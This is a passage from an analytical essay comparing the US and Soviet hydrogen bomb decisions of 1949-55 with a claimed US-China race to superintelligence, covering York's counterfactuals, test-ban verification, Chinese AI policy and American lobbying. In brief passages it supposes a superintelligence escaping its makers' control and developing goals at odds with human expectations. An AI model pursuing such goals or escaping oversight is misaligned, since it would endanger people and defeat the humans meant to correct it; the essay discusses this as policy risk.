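Soviet interest began much earlier. Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist, writes in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997) that spies reported American work on a superbomb from 1945, and that Moscow had a description of the design by September of that year. In October, *The Times* of London reported a physicist's claim that bombs a hundred times as powerful as those used on Japan were now possible. Soviet officials sent a scientist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr, who had recently returned from the United States, whether this was true. Bohr said that a bomb made of some new substance was unreal.

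His answer didn't convince them, but it strengthened their view that the country should concentrate on the fission bomb. In December 1945 four physicists reported on the possibility of a fusion explosion, and the officials who heard them ordered only some measurements. A small group of theorists under Yakov Zel'dovich began studying the problem in 1946.

In March 1948 Fuchs handed a Soviet agent in London a more detailed description. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the atomic project for Stalin, gave its scientific leaders two or three days to assess the description. On 10 June the government ordered more work, including a new group of theorists under Igor Tamm at the Physics Institute in Moscow. By the end of the year one of them, Andrei Sakharov, had proposed the "Layer Cake", a sphere of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Teller had suggested a similar design in 1946, but American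 scientists had largely set it aside.

The Soviet Union had a research programme before Truman's announcement. Stalin responded to the announcement less than four weeks later, on 26 February 1950, by approving an order to develop the Layer Cake as a weapon.

Soviet participants later gave reasons much like Strauss's. Sakharov, quoted on the history site Weapons and Warfare, said he had thought of himself as "a soldier in this new scientific war" and had believed the work was necessary for a balance between the two countries. Goncharov, who worked in Sakharov's department, described the Soviet fission bomb as a response to an American challenge and the hydrogen bomb as a second challenge that his country expected to face. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) also gives the motive as countering a perceived "American threat".

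These recollections are good evidence of how scientists justified the work to themselves, but weaker evidence about Stalin and Beria, who made the decisions and left no comparable explanation. The American papers contain arguments for and against the bomb, whereas the known Soviet orders are mostly task assignments.

### Four tests

The table gives the main tests in megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 0.015 megatons.

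| Date | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | About 10 | Two-stage, too large for any aircraft |
| 12 August 1953 | RDS-6s (Soviet) | 0.4 | Layer Cake, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | About 15 | Two-stage, with solid fuel that made a usable weapon possible |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet) | About 1.6 | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

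Which country had the first hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. Mike produced by far the larger explosion, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that must be kept extremely cold, and the device was unusable in war. The Soviet device of 1953 was a usable weapon, as Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* points out, but its layered design limited how much fusion fuel it could hold. The United States had by then exploded a pure fission bomb slightly more powerful than the Soviet device.

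The design with no fixed limit on its explosive power has two stages. Radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel before the blast can destroy it. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked this out in early 1951, and Soviet physicists did so in the spring of 1954. The American programme did not produce a lasting lead. Goncharov concludes that Soviet scientists had caught up by 1955, though the Americans had started four years before them. The United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union.

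### What each side knew about the other

The commissioners told Truman that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build the hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States, which was roughly correct. Oppenheimer's majority underestimated the Russians when it wrote that they were by no means certain to have one within a decade, since they had a two-stage bomb in six years.

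Supporters of the bomb overestimated Soviet progress. Strauss wrote that a Soviet project might be "well along to completion", and McMahon wrote that Stalin might have the weapon within two years. At the time, the Soviet government had two small groups of theorists at work and had not yet ordered anyone to build a hydrogen bomb. McMahon also counted the physicist Pyotr Kapitza as a Soviet advantage, but Kapitza had fallen out with Beria, left the atomic project and lost his institute.

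The Soviet leadership overestimated the American programme in much the same way. After reading Fuchs's material in May 1948, Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of Soviet nuclear weapons, wrongly had the impression that years of American research had shown the basic design to be sound. Under the American weapons programme of that year, a hydrogen bomb was expected only around 1958, according to McMahon. In *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written seven months after Truman's decision, Los Alamos scientists complained of a severe staff shortage and said they still couldn't tell whether any such weapon was feasible. By the end of 1950, calculations by Ulam, Fermi and others had shown that the original design would fail.

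When Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, neither country had a working design, and each had some reason to think the other was further ahead than it was. In November 1949, Americans mistakenly feared that a Soviet hydrogen bomb project was nearing completion. Truman then announced a determined American programme, so Soviet fears of one were accurate by February 1950.

Americans also feared that Fuchs had given the secret away, but he had left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before the breakthrough. *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted*, a press report on the release of a secret American history of the programme, concludes that he could pass on only faulty ideas. That is nearly right, but his 1948 material also contained an early version of the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel. Soviet physicists failed to see the idea's importance for six years, partly because of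 their own government's secrecy. In Zel'dovich's group only Zel'dovich had permission to read the material, and in 1949 officials refused to show it to Tamm.

### The premises each side used

The American supporters of the bomb used most of the racing argument. They said that the Soviet Union would build the weapon whatever the United States did, and Strauss added that "a government of atheists" would have no moral scruples about it. They also thought a Soviet monopoly would be far worse than an American one. McMahon wrote that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", whereas an American bomb would leave some chance of survival. He agreed that arms races lead to war but defended the bomb as the lesser evil. He also wanted Truman to describe the weapon to the United Nations and offer to give it up in exchange for enforceable controls. He thought only a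 country that refused such an offer would be morally in the wrong.

Oppenheimer's majority rejected the conclusion without denying that the Russians might succeed. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Russians from building their own, and that the United States could survive the Russians building one first because it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. If they were right, the evil racing was meant to avert was much smaller than McMahon thought. They also thought the bomb's danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage.

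Soviet participants needed less speculation to show that their rival would build the bomb, because they had intelligence reports of American work from 1945 and a public statement from the president in 1950. Their rival was also the only country that had used nuclear weapons in war. But they usually gave balance as their reason, which is a claim about Soviet security and requires only a relative ranking. Strauss's rule about being as well armed as any enemy is of the same kind, and a Soviet official could have adopted it unchanged.

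Strauss and Sakharov wanted a balance between the two countries rather than a victory for one, and both got what they had asked for, since each country had the hydrogen bomb by the mid-1950s. Two rivals could not both be satisfied in this way if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. McMahon came closer to today's racing argument, because he wanted the United States to have the bomb first and thought it might make victory in a war possible.

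The hydrogen bomb also differed from superintelligence in the danger its own builders created. A hydrogen bomb has no aims of its own, but both countries misjudged the effects of theirs. Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat far from the test. The Soviet bomb of 1955 had about the expected yield, but the shock at the ground was several times stronger than physicists had calculated. The commissioners had warned that about ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Strauss answered that, according to later studies, it would take many hundreds. By either estimate, a country would have had to explode many bombs to cause a worldwide disaster, whereas a single superintelligence might cause one if its makers lost control of it.

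### Explanations other than fear

People who gain from a weapon have a reason to exaggerate the threat that justifies it. The American armed forces stood to gain a powerful weapon, and McMahon wondered what Los Alamos would do after a few years if it did not work on fusion. Money also mattered. The defence secretary kept cutting the military budget even after the Soviet test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, and McMahon estimated that developing the new bomb would cost less than a sixth as much as the wartime atomic project. But institutional interest does not explain why most members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which would have run the programme, and all the advisers who reported to it opposed an all-out effort.

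Domestic politics probably affected the timing more than the decision itself. The commissioners told Truman in November that McMahon's committee was likely to act within weeks, and that the public would soon hear about the bomb, perhaps through leaks. If Truman had refused to build it, he would have had to defend the refusal in public just after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. But voters and senators would have had little reason to demand the bomb if they had not feared the Soviet Union. Domestic pressure also can't explain why Stalin, who faced no elections, ordered one too.

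Scientific ambition was present in both countries. Fermi suggested the idea of a hydrogen bomb to Teller in 1941, and Goncharov says it became a "messianic obsession" for Teller. Teller's interest began eight years before the first Soviet atomic test, so fear of a Soviet bomb can't have started it. Soviet physicists remembered their 1954 discovery of the two-stage design as a sensation, and half a century later one of them still called its principle extraordinarily beautiful.

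Even Oppenheimer felt the attraction of the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had opposed the programme itself, as well as a crash effort, as he conceded when officials questioned his loyalty in 1954, according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. He changed his position after the breakthrough of 1951, as Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes, and he later called the new design "technically sweet".

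Scientists' ambition explains why they had proposals ready when their governments became frightened, but not why either programme suddenly grew. In both countries the large commitments followed news about the rival. Teller had wanted the bomb for years with only modest support, and got a national programme five months after the Soviet test. Soviet theorists had been at work since 1946, and were ordered to build a weapon within a month of Truman's announcement.

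Stalin may also have wanted the bomb for reasons that had little to do with fear. In 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. Many Americans believed the Soviet government would use any new weapon to expand. The account on Weapons and Warfare calls the blockade a defensive move that Washington misread. Stalin's response to Truman's announcement, the spying and the early research fit both views, since a state might arm either because it fears attack or because it wants to expand. Historians would need to know what Stalin would have done if Truman had decided against the bomb to determine which view is right.

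## Would the Soviet Union have held back if the United States had?

Some of the American government's advisers proposed in 1949, and again in 1952, that the United States hold back from the hydrogen bomb. Stalin would probably not have followed the American example. The proposals may still have been worth trying, because the United States could have waited for his response at little risk.

### Three proposals for restraint

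The majority of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the bomb and hoped to set limits on war "by example". Secretary of State Acheson discussed this with both men and couldn't understand why they expected Moscow to follow. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave solid reasons for this hope.

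According to the committee's joint report, the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed was conditional on the Soviet response, so the United States could have gone ahead if Moscow refused. Fermi testified at a 1954 hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, took up the idea again in early 1952. No country had yet tested a true hydrogen bomb, and Bush thought the first test would end the last chance of preventing such weapons. He took his case to Acheson, but not to Truman. A State Department panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush belonged to, also favoured postponing the test and seeking a ban on such tests with the Soviet Union. Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary and so was not a detached witness,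 thinks the plan to test had by then gained too much technical success and political support for anyone to stop it. The United States exploded Mike that November. One of the accusations at Oppenheimer's security hearing was that he and Bush had urged Acheson to delay the test, according to an article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

### Why a test ban would have needed little trust

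As Oppenheimer's committee had warned, a country could not know that it had a hydrogen bomb until it had exploded one, and it might need many tests. A large explosion throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and winds carry it across borders. American aircraft had collected such debris within a week of the first Soviet fission test. Holloway (1996) credits Lewis Strauss, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate on the Atomic Energy Commission, with starting the effort that made this possible. The same method could therefore be used to police a ban on the hydrogen bomb.

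Each government could have checked whether the other was obeying a test ban without access to its territory. The American plan for an international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union had rejected in 1946, would have needed wide access to Soviet territory. Bush testified in 1954 that a test ban would have been self-policing, because everyone would have known at once if a country broke it. Both countries could also have continued their calculations during a ban, so neither would have had to start from nothing if the other cheated.

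The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did ban tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and the ban had lasted almost twenty years without inspectors when Bundy wrote. But all three already had hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground, so they gave up much less than Stalin would have.

A ban in 1950 would also have had gaps. Oppenheimer's committee strongly favoured testing the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient. Negotiators would have had to permit some fusion reactions and forbid others, or persuade the United States to give up the booster. A country could also have prepared a hydrogen bomb in secret and broken the ban only when it was ready. The committee expected such a country to need many more tests, but the first two-stage device each country tested worked. The United States would have had some warning of a Soviet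 weapon, though perhaps less than the committee thought.

### What Stalin would probably have done

Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his 1990 memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. If the United States had stopped work, they would have taken this as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and they would have carried on either way, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake.

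Sakharov had worked under Beria. He had also campaigned for disarmament for many years by the time he wrote, so he had no obvious wish to make the arms race look inevitable. But his own part in building the Soviet bomb is easier to defend if nothing could have stopped it.

Historical evidence about the two leaders supports him. In 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that an atomic bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Beria apparently suspected disinformation. Years later, when a scientist showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. Since Beria doubted his own spies and scientists, he would hardly have believed an American president who announced that work had stopped.

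Stalin was equally afraid of looking weak. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that after Hiroshima Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to put pressure on him, and he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". He also expected another great war within twenty or thirty years, and prepared for it by investing in rockets, radar and jet aircraft as well as nuclear weapons. His reasons for wanting powerful weapons therefore didn't depend on what the Americans were building in a particular year. According to a notice of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts that Stalin would have returned American restraint, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality".

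The dates of the Soviet decisions leave a little more room for doubt. The government's orders of 1948 had asked scientists only to test whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. A conference in June 1949 drew up a research plan for that year and the next, but Beria made no new administrative decisions about the bomb until the day of Truman's announcement, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996) reports that within four days of Truman's directive, the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic project was discussing how to speed up the work. The order that Stalin approved in February 1950 called for a first test in June 1952.

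Holloway observed in an earlier *Research note*, published when far fewer Soviet documents were available, that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's dates are stronger evidence than this silence, and they suggest that the announcement at least hurried the Soviet government. But Beria had been occupied with the first fission bomb until the end of August 1949, and in December, weeks before Truman's announcement, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory ordered more theorists to join the hydrogen bomb group. The Soviet government would probably still have ordered a hydrogen bomb if Truman had decided against one, though probably later.

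Sakharov was considering an American decision to stop work, which is closest to what Oppenheimer's majority wanted. A test ban would have offered Stalin something in return, because it would have kept the United States from getting a working hydrogen bomb, and he would not have had to take Truman's word for it. He might still have refused an agreement that left him so far behind. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its third fission bomb only at the end of December 1949, while the United States had well over a hundred bombs. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted. Neither government ever raised the subject with the other, so all the evidence about his answer is indirect.

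### York's alternative histories

Herbert York avoided the question of Stalin's intentions by assuming that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In his book *The Advisors* and in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he asked what the United States would then have lost by waiting.

York supposed that the United States would have taken the rest of the committee's advice and improved its fission bombs. It would have tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb by November 1952, as it did in reality. When the Soviet Union tested its Layer Cake in August 1953, it would have caught up with the largest American bomb but not overtaken it. American scientists would have known immediately that part of the energy came from fusion, and the government would have begun a crash programme.

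The real American programme took nearly three years from Truman's announcement to Mike. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have led to a test in April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because computers were much better by then and physicists would have had results from the booster tests.

The Soviet date depends on how much the American tests helped Soviet physicists. York gave two scenarios, one he thought most probable and one he called the worst plausible.

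| First test of a two-stage bomb | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| **Soviet Union** | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the United States would have been no more than about five months behind. York thought this gap would not have mattered, because a country typically needs several years after a first test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster than the Soviet Union. In the meantime, its fission bombs would have been enough to deter an attack.

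Soviet documents published since York wrote give some support to his more probable version. A month after Mike, Beria told the leading physicists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. News of the Bravo test in March 1954 convinced them that the Americans had found an efficient design, and that it must have two stages. Within weeks they had worked out how to build one. But they had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, and had abandoned their version of the original American design a few months before Bravo because their own calculations showed that it would fail. Without the American tests, they might have taken two or three years longer, as York estimated, or the delay might have been much shorter.

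York also suspected that Soviet scientists learned something from Mike's fallout. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a stronger claim, that the debris may well have revealed that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But if Soviet scientists learned it from Mike, they still missed the most important step, which was using radiation to compress the fuel. In January 1954, fourteen months after Mike, Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched a bomb that used hot gas instead.

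York's American dates are also uncertain. Teller and Ulam came up with the two-stage design while physicists were finishing the calculations for George, a fusion experiment that the United States carried out in 1951 in response to the first Soviet bomb. A government that had renounced the hydrogen bomb might have cancelled George, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken without that work. If it had taken several more years, York's case would have rested mainly on the fission bombs.

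### Whether it was safe to find out

York thought the chance that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet bomb was much less than even. But he claimed that finding out would have been safe, and that a small chance of avoiding such a weapon was worth a small risk.

The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. Let s be the chance that the rival would also hold back, G the gain if both do, and C the cost of starting late against a rival that doesn't. Waiting is worthwhile when

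s × G > (1 − s) × C.

If G is ten times C, waiting is worthwhile when s is above about 9%. If York was right that a late start would have done the United States almost no harm, even a very small s would have been enough to justify waiting. If Sakharov was right, s was close to zero under Stalin, but that doesn't show that waiting would have been dangerous. Strauss, however, wrote that if the United States had begun only after a successful Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" in light of York's work.

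Waiting might also have given the two countries a better chance at arms control later. York pointed out that Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more seriously interested in it than Truman and Stalin had been. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. A year later the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would mean the end of world civilization. But by then hydrogen bomb tests had shaken the leaders of both countries, and Malenkov might not have said this without them.

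Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks it fails politically. If a president had renounced the bomb and the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough, the political damage at home would have been severe. This objection is strongest against the unconditional promise that Oppenheimer's majority wanted. If a president had publicly offered a test ban and Moscow had refused, he could have told voters so and gone ahead with the bomb.

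Truman never considered Fermi and Rabi's idea of a test ban. Nobody asked them to develop it, and none of the officials preparing the decision studied it. Oppenheimer had warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much argument to be approved in time. Truman's final meeting with his three advisers lasted seven minutes. Bundy thinks Truman was right to pursue the bomb when the only other course in front of him was to renounce it unilaterally. But he thinks the failure to explore a test ban matters more than whether one would have succeeded. The historian Barton Bernstein asks in the subtitle of *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989) whether the later proposal was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb.

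### Waiting in a race to superintelligence

Sakharov was judging Stalin and Beria, so his view is little help in predicting what China's present leaders would do. York's question about what would be lost by waiting applies more directly to AI, but the answer may be different.

The United States could risk waiting in 1950 partly because bombs take years to manufacture in large numbers. A company that has finished training an AI model can run many copies of it within days on computers it already owns. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival five months ahead might win before the United States caught up. If losing would be three times as bad as mutual restraint would be good, waiting would be worthwhile only if the rival were more than 75% likely to hold back.

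Falling behind would be much less dangerous if Fearon is right that AI could not make a nuclear first strike reliable. Nuclear weapons would then protect a country that had fallen behind, as York thought fission bombs would have done in the 1950s. Factories would also need time to build any weapons that a new AI system designed. Disagreements about whether the United States can safely wait are therefore often about how quickly superintelligence could overcome an existing nuclear arsenal.

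A leader that waits may also slow its rival down, as the Soviet physicists' response to Bravo suggests. Chinese companies can see which American methods succeed, and some train their models on the outputs of American models. If American companies stopped releasing more capable models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, even without an agreement from Beijing. They would still have their own researchers and ideas, so a pause would probably only delay them.

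A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to police than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed. A company that already owns large data centres can train and test an AI model without producing anything like the debris of a hydrogen bomb test. Governments would also have to agree on which step to forbid, since AI systems improve gradually and no single event corresponds to the first explosion. They would need earlier warning too, because a government that discovered a rival's superintelligence only after it was running might have no time to respond.

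## Is China racing, and does it make the same argument?

Racing here means trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. China competes with the United States in AI, but a country can want better and cheaper AI than its rival without wanting to reach superintelligence first. Nobody outside the Chinese government has internal papers showing what it has decided about AI, so outsiders have to judge from its published plans, its spending, and what Chinese officials and companies say. Historians learned what the Soviet government had decided about the hydrogen bomb only after archives opened decades later.

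### What the government is trying to build

The Chinese government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so even that promise may mean less than it seems to. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since steam-powered warships helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War.

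Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued that China is not racing. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not reach it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote his later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and add that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese expert said that some people in China were interested in AGI, but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy.

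The government's actions fit this account. It has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, Beijing discouraged purchases to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would more likely have bought every chip it could get. But a government that expected a long contest might also have refused the chips, to avoid depending on a supplier the United States could cut off.

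The absence of a visible crash programme is good evidence that China doesn't have one only if outsiders would probably have noticed it. Suppose an analyst starts out 50% confident that China has such a programme and thinks there is a 70% chance that outsiders would have noticed it by now. If nothing has been seen, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 23%. If the chance of noticing was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

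### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies have aims much closer to those of their American rivals. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a roadmap to superintelligence and called AGI only the starting point. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

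These ambitions seem to be growing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Alibaba's roadmap suggests that at least one takes both seriously.

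The state is spending heavily too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in support for the AI industry. But that money is for the whole industry, so it is weak evidence of a push for superintelligence. American private investment in AI came to about $286 billion in 2025, against about $12 billion in China. Even with a high estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, the Chinese total would be less than a quarter of the American private figure.

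China is much further behind in computing power than in model quality. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, concedes that American companies have far more of it. But in a column whose title calls the proposed slowdown a cage for Chinese AI, he says Chinese models match the best American ones or are only three to six months behind (Hu Xijin (2026), in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*). Hu is hardly neutral, but the Trump adviser David Sacks, who has the opposite reason to exaggerate, has also spoken of three to six months.

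In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In November an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap with the United States, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

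If the charge is true, it shows that Chinese companies badly want to catch up. It is much weaker evidence that they are trying to reach superintelligence first, because a company can't get ahead of a rival just by copying the rival's model. If they are copying, China's speed also depends partly on America's.

### What people in China say about American AI

The most common Chinese complaint is that the United States wants to hold China back. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that fear-mongering and confrontation served nobody's interest.

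Hu accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the danger. But he thinks Amodei also wants to use the slowdown to trap China, and that China must ask what Washington would do with a slowdown. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society in the United States, describes the problem more neutrally in the ABC News report. She says it is unclear from Beijing's perspective what cooperation on safety would mean while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power.

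*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a more detailed case against an earlier Anthropic proposal. It argues that a pause would protect Anthropic's lead, and notes that the company proposed it three days after filing to sell shares to the public. It also argues that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States and leave foreign intelligence and military operations largely unrestricted. That is a reasonable objection to citing these limits as evidence that an American victory would be better for the whole world.

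Other writers accuse the United States of seeking domination. After the American congressman Brian Mast called the United States the superhero of AI and China the supervillain, Hu Dingkun (2026) reversed the labels in *谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？* ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), published in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Hu wrote that Chinese companies offer their models to every country, while the United States restricts access to its best ones and uses AI for cyberattacks and air strikes. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told Suo Yanqi (2026) in *美前国防官员撰文炒作"中国AI威胁"* that Americans are anxious because China has broken their monopoly. Wang wants China to keep developing its own open models while managing the risks of openness.

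Some Chinese commentators also see a physical threat. In a column the day before his attack on Amodei's essay, Hu Xijin listed recent American statements about Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States would have no tomorrow if China won, and the CIA's deputy director had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage. Hu also claimed that a report by Stokes, the American analyst who has argued for talks with Beijing, openly discussed preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Americans make such statements to persuade one another to race or to prepare for conflict, and Hu presents them to Chinese readers as evidence of American hostility.

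Until recently, Chinese commentators treated loss of control largely as an American problem. Hu wrote that the risk was appearing in the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI. He compared American AI to an enormous brain with a feeble body, and said Chinese AI was developing alongside factories, hospitals and power grids. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). John Rapley argues in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that Beijing is happy for the United States to restrain its own dangerous models but does not intend to slow down because of them.

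The official line may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view.

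### Does anyone make the mirrored argument?

Parts of the American argument have Chinese counterparts. Hu Dingkun presents China's approach to AI as good for the world and America's as harmful, but concludes that the two countries should govern AI together. The closest thing to a call to race came from Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who said at a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (*AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026).

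But Gao was talking about preventing a monopoly, which China could do by staying close behind the United States. Anyone who justifies racing as the lesser evil also has to admit that racing is dangerous, and Gao promised to resist American dominance without discussing the danger. *Qiushi* did describe the danger, but it didn't recommend a race. No prominent Chinese official or scholar seems to have said publicly that superintelligence might kill everyone and that China should hurry to build it anyway, because an American one would be worse.

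The usual Chinese argument is about catching up and self-reliance. It resembles Sakharov's reason for working on the hydrogen bomb, which was to keep a balance between the Soviet Union and the United States. In an interview quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, similarly said that the relationship between China and the United States should be one of "catching up with one another", and that they should jointly install "guardrails and brakes".

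The lack of a public argument for racing in China is weaker evidence that the country isn't racing than the government's failure to pool its computing power. Ambassadors are expected to sound reassuring, officials who did plan to win would have good reason not to announce it, and Chinese newspapers can't print whatever they like.

A country that argues only for catching up can still help sustain a race. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Suppose the Chinese government will not accept being more than six months behind. These goals are incompatible, so each side would have to speed up, or slow the other down, whenever the other came closer to its goal. Both countries could then approach superintelligence quickly even if only the Americans wanted to reach it first.

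### How Washington came to believe in the race

American companies have warned of a race with China for years, often while asking for government money or opposing regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

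The warnings became more insistent after Trump's return to office in January 2025. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had military contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". In its submission to the new administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

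People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, retold a *Wired* investigation into an American group that had paid to spread fear of Chinese AI (*From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, 2026). The group has links to a political fund whose donors include a co-founder of OpenAI.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with private information and an interest in conflict exaggerated foreign threats. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and some of the people making the claim probably believe it. But a self-serving warning, like a government's faith in itself, is weak evidence. Critics of the race can have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape American policy on chips.

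The American government has not raced consistently either. Biden's officials restricted chip exports partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Several of Trump's advisers have rejected that premise. Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which would make the race a competition for customers. The actors most clearly racing to superintelligence are American companies, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think they are racing mainly against each other.

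### Rivals who were not racing

People who were sure they were in a race have been wrong before. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg joined weapons programmes because they feared that a totalitarian enemy was ahead.

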